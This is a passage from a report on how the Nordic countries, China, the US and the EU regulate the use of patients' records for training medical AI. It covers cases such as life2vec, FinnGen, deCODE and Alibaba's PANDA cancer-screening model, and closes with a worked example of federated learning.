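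That estimate is probably too high because it counts each Findata permit once, although a permit covered between 2.2 and 2.6 university hospitals on average. Counting each permit once per hospital, as another of the paper's comparisons does, would put the shortfall at roughly 30%. Researchers may also have responded to the paperwork by applying for fewer, larger projects. Still, permits for other kinds of medical research didn't fall at the same time, so the act is a more likely cause than the pandemic or a lack of money.

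The Finnish government has accepted part of the criticism. Since 1 January 2026 the act no longer applies to register data for clinical trials, and the committees that assess a trial now decide whether it needs the data (Fimea's *Amendments to the Act on the Secondary Use* (2025)). The government planned to bring in the rest of the reform on 1 May 2026. The law firm Dittmar & Indrenius expects faster applications and easier international cooperation, partly because applicants will be able to bypass Findata (*The reform of the Finnish Act on the Secondary Use*). The innovation fund Sitra wants to go further, arguing in *Fragmented health data and expertise must be unified* that data silos and rigid permitting still keep Finland from using its records for AI.

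### FinnGen

FinnGen, Finland's best-known health data project, has a different legal basis. It started in 2017 and links the genomes of about 500,000 Finns to their register histories. New participants gave broad consent to a biobank. FinnGen also uses samples from older studies, which Finnish law let researchers move into biobanks after notifying the donors and giving them a chance to refuse.

More than ten drug companies, including Pfizer, AstraZeneca and Novartis, have funded FinnGen together with the state agency Business Finland. In return, the companies see the results of each data release a year before FinnGen publishes them as summary statistics, so they have a head start in choosing drug targets. Anyone can then download the summary statistics for free. The companies must analyse individual records in a secure environment and can't take them away.

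The Finnish population grew from a small number of founders, so some harmful genetic variants that are very rare elsewhere are common enough in Finland to study. In a 2023 paper in *Nature* on the first 224,737 participants, FinnGen's researchers examined 15 diseases that large studies had already covered and found 30 new associations. Most of the associated variants were more common in Finland than elsewhere. The method they used tests variants one at a time and doesn't need a large AI model.

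### Denmark and life2vec

Statistics Denmark and the Danish Health Data Authority (Sundhedsdatastyrelsen) authorise universities, public agencies and companies based in Denmark to use register data. Staff at these institutions work with the data on remote computers that the two authorities run. A foreign researcher normally needs a Danish partner.

The most ambitious AI model from this system is life2vec, which Germans Savcisens built during his PhD at the Technical University of Denmark. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023), Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues combined hospital diagnoses with records of income, jobs, working hours and addresses from 2008 to 2015. They excluded people who had too little data or were outside the study's age range, which left 3.25 million residents.

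They turned each record into a short sentence in an artificial language. A salary payment might become four "words", for the industry, the town, the income band and the occupation. The model also received the person's age and the number of days since 1 January 2008. Training then had two stages:

1. The team hid some of the words in each life history, and the model learned to fill them in. It also learned to recognise histories in which events had swapped places.
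2. The team then trained it on a specific question, such as whether a person would die within four years of 1 January 2016.

During the first stage, the model arranged 100 income bands in the right order, although nothing in its input identified them as amounts of money.

The team tested Life2vec's predictions of death on people aged 35 to 65, for whom death is fairly rare and hard to predict. Life2vec scored 0.41 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, 11% better than the best alternative, an older type of neural network trained on the same data. Since the older network came fairly close, the data probably mattered more than the model. Using the full employment records instead of only part of them made a large difference, with or without the health data. American hospital databases generally lack such records.

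The model was less accurate for people with few health records, and its accuracy differed greatly between people born in Denmark and people born abroad. Its data ended before the pandemic.

Anyone can download the code for life2vec, but not the trained model. The model card in the supplement to *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* describes the licence as "Not for public use or distribution" and lists the intended users as academics based in Denmark and staff at Statistics Denmark. Other researchers must apply for access through Statistics Denmark, which forbids using such models to make decisions about individuals.

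The export rules explain much of this. Under Statistics Denmark's *Rules on transfer of analysis results*, users may take out tables with at least three people in each cell. The permitted file types include spreadsheets, documents and images, but no standard format for model weights. Software scans the files for individual records, and staff check a sample as well as every file over one megabyte. Users are still responsible for making sure their files follow the rules.

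The Danish Health Data Authority relies on heavy penalties. If one user exports individual records, even by accident, the authority immediately closes access for everyone at that user's institution, normally for at least a month (Sundhedsdatastyrelsen's *Hjemsendelse af analyseresultater* (2025)). Sharing a password can have the same result. UK Biobank also banned institutions after its breach, but Danish universities know the likely penalty in advance, which gives them a strong reason to supervise their staff.

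### Denmark's new rules for health AI

Danish researchers can use health data without consent under a section of the Data Protection Act that limits its use to research and statistics, so models trained on it are hard to bring into hospitals. In March 2025 the health minister proposed a clear legal basis for using health data in decision support for patient care, including with AI (Løhde 2025, *Skriftlig fremsættelse*). The bill extended this to data that researchers had already processed under the research rule. The Danish parliament, Folketinget, passed the law in June 2025.

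*Lov om Digital Sundhed Danmark*, which the Folketing passed in December 2025, also makes a new public body, Digital Health Denmark, the single place to apply for health data. The new body will start work on 1 January 2027 and absorb the Danish Health Data Authority, according to the Authority's *Digital Health Denmark*.

A draft order on a single contact point, *Bekendtgørelse om Ét Kontaktpunkt*, sets a 90-day limit for decisions, which can be extended by another 90 days. Other authorities that hold data could still refuse to release them if they found the legal basis insufficient. The draft also lets operators of computing platforms apply for approval to host health data. That could matter for AI because researchers have mostly used register data on the authorities' own machines, and Denmark has had a large AI supercomputer, Gefion, since 2024. The contact point was still a project in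 May 2026. That month's agenda for a committee of Danmarks Datavindue, Statistics Denmark's data service, also included changes to the export rules (*Dagsorden Forskningsudvalget møde 21. maj 2026*, 2026).

### Iceland's database and deCODE

Iceland tried to give its population's medical records to one company, deCODE genetics, which Kári Stefánsson founded in Reykjavik in 1996 to look for disease genes in a small population with detailed family trees. In December 1998 parliament passed a law for a national database of medical records, and in 2000 the government gave deCODE a 12-year licence to build and profit from it. The law presumed patients' consent unless they opted out. About 20,000 people, roughly 7% of the population, opted out, and many doctors refused to hand over records.

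Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir wanted to keep her dead father's records out of Iceland's planned health database, but officials told her that she could object only on her own behalf. In November 2003 Iceland's Supreme Court ruled in her favour, and the database was never built. The court found that her father's records could reveal inherited traits she shared, and that the law did not do enough to protect privacy because so many details about each person would remain after names were removed.

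deCODE survived by asking for consent. More than half of Iceland's adults eventually volunteered for its studies, and the company linked their DNA to medical data and family trees. Good science did not make it profitable, however, and it went bankrupt in 2009. The American drug company Amgen bought it in 2012 for $415 million.

deCODE still works in Reykjavik and later sequenced about half of UK Biobank's genomes. In January 2024, Amgen and the chip maker Nvidia announced an AI supercomputer at deCODE's headquarters. Stefánsson left in May 2025, and Amgen still owns the company. Iceland has therefore kept the laboratory and some of the AI work, while an American company decides what to do with both.

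In 2015 deCODE showed that it could combine consenting volunteers' genomes with family trees to estimate the DNA of relatives who had never taken part. It could identify many carriers of a dangerous breast cancer variant, but the authorities did not let it warn people who had not agreed to be told.

### Sweden and Norway

A Swedish ethics authority must approve research on sensitive personal data, even when the study uses only registers, while Danish and Finnish register studies usually need no such review. But Sweden's health agency can send coded files to a university, where researchers may analyse them on the university's computers. This makes it easier to get enough computing power than in Denmark, although Statistics Sweden keeps most of its data on a remote platform. Sweden's national patient register leaves out GP visits.

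In 2021, four years before Denmark acted, Norway changed its law to let officials lift the duty of confidentiality for developing AI decision support. Norway also halted a national analysis platform for health data that year, partly because of doubts about whether American cloud companies could lawfully hold the records.

### Why have the registers produced few large models?

The five Nordic countries have about 28 million people, while Epic's Cosmos covers 304 million patients. No single team can easily pool the five countries' records, because each country has its own permits and computers. Savcisens and colleagues had 2.28 million people in their training set and cut each history off at 2,560 tokens. They therefore had at most about 5.8 billion tokens, about 2% of the number in the data for Epic's latest model.

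Registers are also better suited to epidemiology than to generative AI. Having every vaccinated child in the data matters a great deal when comparing rates of autism. But a model that predicts a patient's next laboratory result needs laboratory results to learn from, and most national registers hold mainly coded diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions, and rarely doctors' notes or scans.

The registers can still support good models of single diseases. In 2023 a team from Copenhagen and Harvard used the records of 6 million Danish patients, 24,000 of them with pancreatic cancer, to predict who would develop the disease. The model's AUC was 0.88 for a diagnosis within three years, but it fell to 0.71 when the team applied the model to American veterans without retraining it. Delphi-2M's performance fell much less between Britain and Denmark.

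Commercial incentives are weaker too. Epic can sell software with its models built in to thousands of hospitals, while a Nordic company has a small home market and often can't get the data. Suomi.fi lists research, official planning and teaching as purposes for a Finnish permit to use pseudonymised records, but not product development. FinnGen and deCODE grew large after drug companies and investors funded them, though both also depended on public registers. Complete data attracted that funding in genetics, where a single finding can lead to a drug. No one has spent comparable sums on a general model of Nordic medical records.

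The advantage of having everyone's records may also shrink. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes a model built on language models that beat traditional methods on 18 kinds of task, using data from about 65,000 people. The researchers estimate that life2vec used data from about 15 times as many. If this approach works for medical predictions, detailed records of a moderate sample could be more useful than sparse records of a whole country.

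### The test project

A Danish university team could get one million linked records without asking for consent, and identity numbers would make the records easy to link. It could train the model on an authority's computers if they were powerful enough. Publishing the weights would be much harder. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 22 million parameters is about 44 megabytes, far above the size at which Statistics Denmark holds files for checking. The agency's standard transfer tool wouldn't accept the usual formats, so the team would need a special agreement. The Danish Health Data Authority treats exporting a file its staff can't read as seriously as exporting individual records, and the whole university could lose its access as a result.

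In Finland the team would apply to Findata, or possibly to each data holder under the reformed law, and then rent an audited computing environment. It would also have to convince Findata, whose role includes judging whether data are anonymous, that the model's weights were anonymous. Iceland has fewer than 400,000 people, too few for the project. A Swedish university might be the best place to try, because it could train the model on its own computers. It would still have to decide whether the weights contained personal data, and would be responsible if it decided wrongly.

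## How do Chinese hospitals and companies use patient data for AI?

China gives every citizen an identity number, as Denmark does, but it has no national agency like Finland's Findata, where researchers can request linked records from the whole country. AI developers mostly get patient data from large public hospitals, each of which makes its own agreements. About one in ten Chinese hospitals is in the top grade, and these handle more than half of all hospital visits because patients can usually go to them without first seeing a family doctor. A developer can therefore find many cases of a rare disease by working with only one or two of these hospitals.

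### What the law requires

China's Personal Information Protection Law took effect on 1 November 2021. It requires an organisation that uses personal information to have the person's consent or one of six other grounds, such as a contract, a legal duty or a public health emergency (*Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, translated by Creemers and Webster, 2021). Scientific research is not on the list, although other laws may add grounds.

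Chinese law treats health information as sensitive and requires "separate consent" to use it, meaning that the patient agrees to that particular use rather than signing a general form. A hospital that gives records to another organisation for that organisation's own purposes must tell each patient who will receive them and why, and get separate consent for the transfer. A change of purpose requires new consent. Getting this consent from a million past patients would be close to impossible.

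The law leaves two ways around these requirements. Anonymised data fall outside it, but only if nobody can identify the person or reverse the process. The China chapter of Chambers' legal guide *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026), written by the law firm Fangda Partners, reports that no legal standard exists for anonymising health data. Developers combine several de-identification methods and hope that the remaining risk is acceptable. In the United States, a hospital can de-identify data under HIPAA by removing 18 listed identifiers.

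A hospital can also hire a company to process records on its behalf. The company may use the data only for the agreed purpose and must return or delete it when the contract ends. This arrangement suits a company building software for that hospital better than one that wants to keep the data for its next product.

Legal scholars have criticized China's lack of a research rule for years. *Privacy Protection in Using Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* found the Chinese exceptions to consent much harder to apply than HIPAA's research waivers. Four years later, *Legal protection of personal health information in medical AI applications in China* made nearly the same criticism. Yao and Yang (2023) add in *Overcoming personal information protection challenges involving real-world data* that concern for patients' confidentiality has limited the legitimate use of hospital data in China.

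Hospitals must also approve any sharing of data with outsiders and assess security risks before installing an AI diagnostic system. Breaches of the Data Security Law can bring fines of up to 2 million yuan (about $280,000) or the loss of a licence. A voluntary national standard describes how to request hospital data for secondary use, but it covers only non-profit uses of data that do not identify anyone.

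### What ethics committees allow

A hospital's ethics committee often decides whether researchers need patients' consent. In February 2023, China revised its rules for these committees and extended them beyond health institutions to universities and research institutes (Mok, *Measures for Ethics Reviews of Life Science and Medical Research Involving Humans*, 2023). *Reflection and Practice on Exemption from Ethical Review* (2023) describes the revision as the first in China to exempt some studies from review.

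The exemption from ethical review covers research on anonymised data, for example, but not projects that involve sensitive personal information or commercial interests, so most collaborations with companies would not qualify. *Challenges and Implementation Suggestions for Exemption from Ethical Review* also points to a lack of detailed rules for applying the exemption.

A review committee can also let researchers proceed without consent. Chinese hospitals commonly use such waivers for old records and scans, and they continued to do so after the 2021 law took effect, even though that law doesn't mention them. Regulators have rarely intervened. The Chambers guide describes no significant or systematic enforcement against medical AI, though authorities fined a Beijing company in 2023 for poor security in its gene analysis software.

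The law therefore gives patients in China stronger rights than they have in hospitals. The gap is narrower in the United States, where patients have weaker legal rights.

### How records reach developers

Companies usually partner with hospitals. The company provides engineers and computing power, and the hospital provides patient records and doctors who can label them. Chambers lists joint projects between the AI company SenseTime and West China Hospital, and between iFLYTEK, a speech recognition company, and Anhui Provincial Hospital. The device regulator expects developers to document where their training data came from, so a company that plans to sell its software has a reason to get the hospital's approvals in order.

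Local governments also combine health records. In 2016 the central government chose Fuzhou, Xiamen, Nanjing and Changzhou as sites for the first regional health data centres. Yinzhou, a district of the eastern city of Ningbo, has linked medical, public health and death records for more than a million adults, and researchers from Peking University have used them to study heart disease. But a platform like this covers only one district or city, so a developer who wants data from another has to start again with the government there.

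Since 2022 national policy has encouraged governments to make money from public data without handing over the raw files. Three arrangements are meant to achieve this:

- Under authorised operation, a government licenses a company to process public data on a controlled platform and sell the resulting products. National rules for this took effect in March 2025.
- Data exchanges, such as those in Guiyang and Shanghai, list data products for sale and check their legal basis. Most trade in data still happens privately.
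- In a trusted data space, each holder keeps its own data, and shared software enforces the conditions under which others may use them.

The slogan for this approach is that data should be "usable but not visible". The 2022 policy lists models among the products that governments may offer the public instead of raw data.

Practical obstacles remain under all of these arrangements. Hospitals buy record software from competing suppliers and code the same illness differently. Patients move freely between hospitals, so each hospital holds only part of their history. Smaller hospitals often have older scanners and less detailed notes. A hospital that shares its records takes on legal risk for little reward, and its own doctors may want the data for their research. Hospitals can refuse to share, as GPs in England could, and China has no law like the European Health Data Space that obliges them to.

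### The government's plans

China's cabinet described health data as an important strategic resource in 2016, as Thibaut (2026), in *Balancing openness and control*, recounts. Thibaut argues that the country's ambitions in AI have increased the pressure to combine data at home while strengthening the case for keeping them from foreigners. Recent plans set these goals:

| Plan | Issued | What it aims for |
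|---|---|---|
| Three-year plan for the use of data in 12 sectors, including health | January 2024 | More than 300 model uses and double the volume of data trading by the end of 2026 |
| Reference guide to AI in health care | November 2024 | Describes 84 uses, from reading scans to managing hospitals |
| Plan for trusted data spaces | November 2024 | More than 100 by 2028, across all sectors |
| Opinions on AI in health care | November 2025 | High-quality health datasets by 2027; AI support for nearly all primary care, and routine use in larger hospitals, by 2030 |

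These targets are mostly for the number of projects. A city can present an exemplary use of health data without any outside developer getting records, so meeting the 2026 goal would be weak evidence that such developers have access to them.

As of August 2026, China's public health insurance did not reimburse any AI health product, according to Chambers. Developers have to either persuade hospitals to pay for software from their own budgets or offer it as part of a trial.

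### The China Kadoorie Biobank

The China Kadoorie Biobank, China's best-known research cohort, is a partnership between Oxford University and Chinese institutions. It recruited about 512,000 adults aged 30 to 79 from five urban and five rural areas between 2004 and 2008. Roughly 30% of those invited took part, a far higher share than in UK Biobank. Participants gave written consent, and researchers follow their health through death and disease registers and health insurance records.

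Researchers in any country can apply to use the biobank's questionnaires, physical measurements and records of later illness. To use its genetic data, they generally have to collaborate with the biobank's team because of China's rules on human genetic resources. The biobank is useful for studying how diet, smoking or blood pressure affects disease, but it has few scans, so companies building imaging AI have gone to hospitals.

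### PANDA's training data

PANDA is the best-documented example of the hospital route. DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research arm, built the model with hospitals to find pancreatic cancer on CT scans taken without an injected contrast dye. Doctors usually look for this cancer on scans with the dye, which makes tumours easier to see. Scans without it are cheaper and far more common, but early tumours are nearly invisible on them.

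This made the training data hard to label, since radiologists could not mark tumours they could not see. Cao, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning*, describe how they used patients who had both kinds of scan:

1. A radiologist outlined the tumour on the scan with dye.
2. Software aligned the two scans and copied the outline onto the one without dye.
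3. The model learned to find the tumour on the scan without dye, using surgical pathology to confirm what it was.

PANDA's training set contained 3,208 patients treated at one Shanghai institute between 2015 and 2020. Of these, 1,431 had the main type of pancreatic cancer, 839 had other lesions, and 938 had a healthy pancreas. The model first locates the pancreas, then looks for a lesion and estimates its type.

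Ethics committees at all ten participating institutions waived consent, and the team removed identifying details before training and testing. Two sets of scans date from December 2021 and February 2022, after the new privacy law took effect. The team hasn't published the full dataset because the committees don't allow it.

### How well PANDA worked

The table shows how well PANDA detected any pancreatic lesion. Sensitivity is the share of people with a lesion whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without one whom it does not flag.

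| Patients tested | Number | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others from the Shanghai institute | 291 | 94.9% | 100% |
| Nine other hospitals, seven in mainland China, one in Taiwan and one in Prague | 5,337 | 93.3% | 98.8% |
| Consecutive patients in Shanghai | 16,420 | 84.6% | 99.0% |
| Later patients in Shanghai, with an upgraded model | 4,110 | About as before the upgrade | 99.9%, adjusted |

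News reports often quote the model's 99.9% specificity, which comes from the smaller of the two groups of consecutive patients. Cao and colleagues had retrained the model on its earlier mistakes, and they didn't count false alarms that turned out to be other problems in or near the pancreas. Excluding these is reasonable if doctors would want to know about those problems, but it makes the model look more accurate as a cancer test than it is.

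Small differences in specificity matter because pancreatic cancer is rare. Among 100,000 adults, about 13 have it. At 99.9% specificity, the model would raise about 100 false alarms and find perhaps 11 cancers, so about one alarm in ten would be correct. At 99.0%, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and about one alarm in 90 would be correct.

PANDA got a better test at a hospital in Ningbo, where doctors began running it in November 2024 on scans that patients were having for other reasons. According to Wang's early 2026 New York Times report, *AI technology PANDA is helping doctors find deadly tumours in China*, the model analyzed more than 180,000 scans and issued about 1,400 alerts. Doctors decided that about 300 needed follow-up, and they found about two dozen cancers, 14 of them at an early stage.

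About one in 12 follow-ups found a cancer, close to Cao and colleagues' prediction of one in ten alarms. Doctors first had to check the scans themselves to dismiss about 1,100 alerts. The model flagged about 0.8% of scans, more than its best published specificity would suggest, though some alerts were for real illnesses such as pancreatitis. Ajit Goenka, a radiologist at the Mayo Clinic in the US, worried that hundreds of healthy people had been frightened and sent for invasive tests. The hospital also lacked the staff to contact everyone who needed follow-up.

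*AI医生的“全科时代”来了* (Xia Ying, 2026) reports a later count of 84 cancers, 43 of them early, from more than 240,000 scans by early August 2026. That would mean about 60 more cancers from 60,000 more scans, over seven times the earlier rate. The two counts are hard to compare because they probably follow different rules, for instance on whether to include cancers that doctors already suspected.

Xia also reports a trial in Shanghai where 90% of patients in the screened group survived for a year, against 49% in the comparison group. Finding a cancer earlier lengthens the time between diagnosis and death even if treatment changes nothing, so this gap overstates the benefit. Proving that PANDA saves lives would require a trial that compares pancreatic cancer deaths among everyone screened with those among everyone not screened.

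DAMO's screening tools are in use at public hospitals across China and at Meinian, a chain of check-up centres. PANDA received "breakthrough device" status from the US Food and Drug Administration in April 2025 (Shen, in *Alibaba’s AI cancer detection tool clears FDA hurdle for faster approval process*). DAMO's screening models have also entered the Chinese regulator's channel for innovative devices, according to ifeng's *阿里巴巴达摩院推出肝癌AI模型* (2026). These programmes speed up review but do not grant approval for sale.

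DAMO has used the same approach for other diseases. Xinhua's *Chinese AI diagnostic model detects 15 missed liver cancer cases in clinical trial* (2026) reports that a DAMO liver model analysed scans from more than 10,000 patients over two months and helped doctors find 15 tumours they had overlooked, all of which had spread from cancers elsewhere in the body.

### Does China lead because privacy is weak?

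People often attribute China's progress in medical AI to weak privacy protection, sometimes by analogy with facial recognition companies that benefited from government data. The best evidence for this view is DAMO's newest model, RADAR, which Alibaba released in September 2026. It identifies 146 findings across 18 parts of the abdomen. According to its download page, RADAR was trained on more than 400,000 CT examinations and their radiology reports (Hugging Face's *RADAR*). Merlin, a similar model from Stanford University, was trained on just over 15,000 CT examinations (NIH's *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments*).

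Collecting 400,000 examinations is easier when hospitals waive consent and rarely face penalties. RADAR also drew on hospitals outside a single elite centre. Syfrah's *Rapid Abdominal Diagnosis With AI & Radiology* (2025), a copy of the study's registration, names district and county hospitals as collaborators of a large hospital in Hangzhou.

But American law would also have allowed a dataset of that size. Epic used far more patients' records without asking any of them, and an American ethics board can waive consent for old scans much as the Chinese committees did. PANDA's developers needed only 3,208 patients, and they succeeded because they had surgical results and paired scans for each cancer patient, which a specialist hospital in Boston or London could also collect.

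Controls on health data are not loose everywhere in China. Yao and Yang describe researchers held back by confidentiality rules, and Chinese developers sometimes find foreign data easier to use. DAMO trained a second version of RADAR entirely on Stanford's Merlin dataset, which outside researchers can download, while DAMO's own 400,000 examinations remain private.

Other explanations fit PANDA at least as well. Chen Ran (2026) reports in *阿里达摩院医疗 AI，十年拼出一张图* that China performs more than 100 million CT scans without dye each year. Many people get one at a routine check-up, and in Ningbo it costs about $25 before insurance. A tool that reads these scans therefore has a much larger potential market in China than in countries where healthy people seldom have CT scans. Alibaba could also support a small team for years before the work produced results. The team also drew on international expertise,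 including that of researchers at DAMO's New York office and Johns Hopkins University.

Access to data hasn't guaranteed commercial success. Chen reports that three Chinese imaging AI companies, Keya Medical, Infervision and Shukun, applied unsuccessfully to list in Hong Kong, while another, Yitu, sold its medical business. Many of these companies had built similar tools for spotting lung nodules, which doctors could already do. Weak enforcement probably sped up DAMO's work, but its rivals' sales problems suggest that hospital demand mattered more to which companies survived.

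### The test project

A team that needed records for one million patients could get them from a very large Chinese hospital, but those records would miss care received elsewhere. A district platform like Yinzhou's would give a fuller history, and it already covers about that many people. The team would need approval from the local health authority and an ethics committee. The committee would probably waive patient consent if the team removed identifying details. A company could join through a contract to process data for the hospital. Using genetic data or working with a foreign partner would bring separate national controls.

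The project could then train its model on the hospital's or the government's computers. There is a precedent for publishing the weights, since RADAR was trained on Chinese patients' scans and anyone can download its weights. However, a model that generates whole patient histories may be more likely to reproduce a real person's record than one that recognises findings on a scan. Without a legal standard for anonymous data, the hospital would have to judge that risk and be responsible for any mistake.

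A commercial partner might object to releasing a model before any official did. Chambers reports that Chinese medical AI companies often protect their model weights as trade secrets. DAMO's decision to give RADAR away was a business choice that few smaller companies could afford.

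## What happens when countries stop sharing health data?

Governments regulate both foreign and domestic use of their residents' health data. The United States and China now restrict foreign use mainly on grounds of national security, while the EU's limits on sending data abroad come from privacy law. In all three places, a medical AI project that is lawful domestically may become unlawful, or much slower, when a foreign partner joins.

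### The American rule on bulk data

Until 2025, HIPAA let an American company sell de-identified patient records to a buyer in almost any country. On 8 April 2025, the Justice Department began restricting such sales under *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), a rule published in the Federal Register. The rule names six "countries of concern": China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The restrictions also apply to companies based in those countries, foreign companies in which they own at least half, and foreigners who mainly live there.

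The rule applies once the data pass a certain volume within 12 months:

| Type of data | Applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 Americans |
| Other molecular data, such as protein measurements | 1,000 Americans |
| Health data, such as diagnoses and test results | 10,000 Americans |
| A mixture of types | The lowest threshold for any type in the dataset |

A set of 101 genomes with medical histories attached is enough to fall under the Justice Department's rule. The rule also covers anonymised, de-identified or encrypted data, so de-identifying data by HIPAA's methods does not exempt it.

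American companies may not sell or license bulk data to restricted parties, or make any deal that gives those parties access to bulk genomic data or samples that could yield it. The companies may still hire staff, use suppliers and accept investment from the six countries if they meet federal security requirements, which include encryption and limits on who can see the data. A company that sells data to a buyer elsewhere, such as in France, must bar the buyer by contract from reselling it to the six countries.

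The exemptions mostly protect the drug industry. Companies can send de-identified data to Chinese regulators to get a drug approved, and share them in trials that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The rule also exempts data in open repositories, where developers abroad such as DAMO often get training data.

It is unclear whether the rule covers model weights. In one of its examples, a company licenses an algorithm in order to extract personal data from it, which counts as evasion. An ordinary licence for a medical model would probably not count, but a lawyer would want to know how much of its training data the model could reproduce.

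### The NIH and Chinese biotechnology

The Justice Department exempted some transactions by organisations that receive federal grants, and left federal agencies to write their own rules for those transactions. The NIH went further. According to NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), institutions in the six countries lost access on 4 April 2025 to every NIH repository that requires approval, whatever the amount of data. The ban depends on where the institution is, so a Chinese citizen at an American university can still apply.

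Since 24 October 2025, NIH has also barred researchers it funds from sending Americans' biological samples to the six countries, even without names attached. It allows three exceptions: when law or an international agreement requires the transfer, when the donor consents and a foreign laboratory has expertise that is urgently needed and that no other country can offer, and when donors request the transfer for their own care. In December 2025, NIH proposed putting more research data under controlled access. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, lists health data and images of the head among the types affected, so the change would matter to teams abroad that build AI for brain scans.

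Congress acted against Chinese suppliers that month by passing a version of the BIOSECURE Act in the annual defence law. The act will bar federal agencies from buying equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern", or funding work that uses them. It gave the White House budget office until 18 December 2026 to list the companies. The Pentagon's existing list of Chinese military companies, which includes the gene sequencing company BGI, is one starting point.

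China has begun to respond with proposed restrictions of its own. *China looks to ban foreign acquisitions of critical biopharma platforms* (Liu, 2026) describes an October draft that would ban or restrict exports of key technologies, including some for cell and gene therapy, as Washington tightened its control over deals for Chinese drugs.

### China's rules on human genetic resources

China began to control the export of its people's DNA in 1998, amid alarm about American-led studies that had collected blood in rural Anhui province. A 2019 State Council regulation, supplemented by detailed rules in 2023, sets out the system for managing "human genetic resources", the Chinese legal term for human samples containing genetic material and the information derived from them. The National Health Commission took over the system from the science ministry on 1 May 2024, according to Covington's *China's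 NHC Issues Updated Guidelines on Human Genetic Resources Management* (2025). The commission published revised rules on 11 November 2026, effective the same day.

Foreign organisations may not collect or store Chinese genetic resources in China, or send them abroad. They may do research with them only alongside a Chinese institution, which Xinhua's *China issues revised rules on management of human genetic resources* (2026) lists among the provisions of the final text. The National Health Commission's draft of May 2026, which had 60 articles to the final version's 61, gives the details of the permissions:

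| Activity | Requirement in the May 2026 draft |
|---|---|
| Collecting samples for a large population study | Approval above 10,000 people |
| Storing samples as a platform for research | Approval |
| Joint research with a foreign party | Approval, on a joint application |
| Trial to get a product approved in China, with no samples sent abroad | Filing beforehand |
| Sending samples abroad | Approval and an export certificate |
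| Giving genetic information to a foreign party | Advance report, with a copy for the government |

The draft defines a foreign party as an institution in which foreigners directly or indirectly hold at least 50% of the shares, votes or similar interests. The 2023 rules also counted companies that foreigners controlled by contract or through a smaller stake. Many Chinese start-ups use such arrangements to raise money abroad. Under the draft, an AI company with 40% foreign ownership would count as Chinese. Mainland-controlled institutions in Hong Kong and Macau would also count as Chinese, whereas the American rule treats both cities as part of China.

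*China's HGR Draft Rules Signal Regulatory Easing* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the draft as a loosening that keeps the basic structure. The old threshold for collecting samples was 3,000 people. If no genetic information leaves China, the commission should confirm a trial filing the day it arrives or the next working day. Scientists who want to publish can deposit their data with the national bioinformation centre instead of filing a separate report. The 2023 rules also required a security review before anyone gave foreigners genome sequences from more than 500 people. The draft sets no such threshold, although the State Council's regulation still requires a review if a transfer could affect public health or national security.

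In joint research, Chinese scientists must still take a substantial part throughout, and the foreign partner must give them access to all records and supply a backup. The commission has 20 working days to decide, with a possible extension of ten, not counting the time its experts spend on a technical assessment.

Much medical AI is not subject to these rules. The Ministry of Science and Technology's 2023 rules excluded clinical records, scans, and protein and metabolic data from the definition of genetic information. The draft still excludes these data on their own, but covers disease information linked to a genome. A model like PANDA, which reads scans, therefore needs no genetic resources permit, while one that predicts disease from DNA and medical history does.

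Scans and records are still personal information. Under rules that China's internet regulator issued in 2024, an organisation must pass a government security assessment if it sends sensitive information on 10,000 or more people abroad in a year. The American threshold for health data is nearly the same, but China's rule, unlike the American one, doesn't apply to anonymised data.

### Europe and the stalled NIH projects

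The GDPR allows personal data to leave the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) if they stay protected, instead of listing hostile countries. Data can move freely to places whose laws the European Commission has judged adequate, such as Japan and the United Kingdom. Elsewhere, the sender usually signs standard contract clauses with the recipient. There are exceptions, such as when people explicitly consent to a particular transfer, but regulators expect researchers to use them only occasionally.

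The NIH can't easily sign the standard clauses, because they would make a US federal agency answer to European courts and accept European audits. When the GDPR took effect in 2018, Finland's public health institute stopped sending data to a diabetes study that Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, had pursued with Finnish colleagues for about 25 years. The EU's highest court made transfers harder in July 2020 by requiring senders to check whether American surveillance law undermined the clauses.

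In April 2021, three groups of European academies (ALLEA, EASAC and FEAM) reported in *International Sharing of Personal Health Data for Research* that obstacles to data sharing had affected more than 5,000 collaborative projects between the NIH and European countries in 2019. That figure is best read as the number of projects exposed to the problem, since many continued with data they already held or with samples that had no names attached. The academies asked the European Commission for a legal route that public research bodies could use.

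A 2023 agreement between the EU and the United States made it easy again to transfer personal data to American companies that certify their compliance. The NIH and most universities can't join. A European hospital can therefore find it easier to send patient data to a technology company than to the NIH, the world's largest public funder of medical research. From 2029, the European Health Data Space will also require personal health data to be processed in the EU or in countries whose data protection is judged adequate.

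### Moving the analysis instead of the data

Researchers can try to avoid these barriers by leaving the records where they are. Hospitals in the OHDSI network, an international research collaboration, convert their records into a common format and run the same code. They send back only summary results, such as the number of patients who had a stroke on each drug. Like OpenSAFELY, this approach is better suited to comparing treatments than to training large AI models.

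Restrictions on sharing health data abroad can still apply when a foreign researcher logs in to a secure environment. The American rule counts remote viewing as access, and European regulators count it as a transfer. Under the British guidance that followed the UK Biobank breach, data holders should also consider where applicants are based.

Federated learning moves the model. Suppose it has a single adjustable number, *w*, and predicts that a patient will stay *w* days in hospital for each chronic illness. Hospital A has 6,000 patients whose records fit best with *w* = 2. Hospital B, in another country, has 2,000 patients whose records fit best with *w* = 4. One round of training works like this:

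1. A central server sends both hospitals a starting value of *w* = 1.
2. Each hospital trains on its own patients for a short time, which here moves *w* halfway to its own best value. Hospital A reaches 1.5 and Hospital B reaches 2.5.
3. The hospitals send back only the changes, +0.5 and +1.5.
4. The server averages the changes, weighted by the number of patients: (6,000 × 0.5 + 2,000 × 1.5) / 8,000 = 0.75. The new value is 1.75.

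The next round gives 2.125, and later rounds approach 2.5. Pooling all 8,000 records would give the same answer if the two hospitals' patients had similar numbers of illnesses. But 2.5 is too high for Hospital A and too low for Hospital B. Real hospitals also differ in this way, for example because one discharges patients to nursing homes sooner. A larger model can adapt only if the difference appears in its data.

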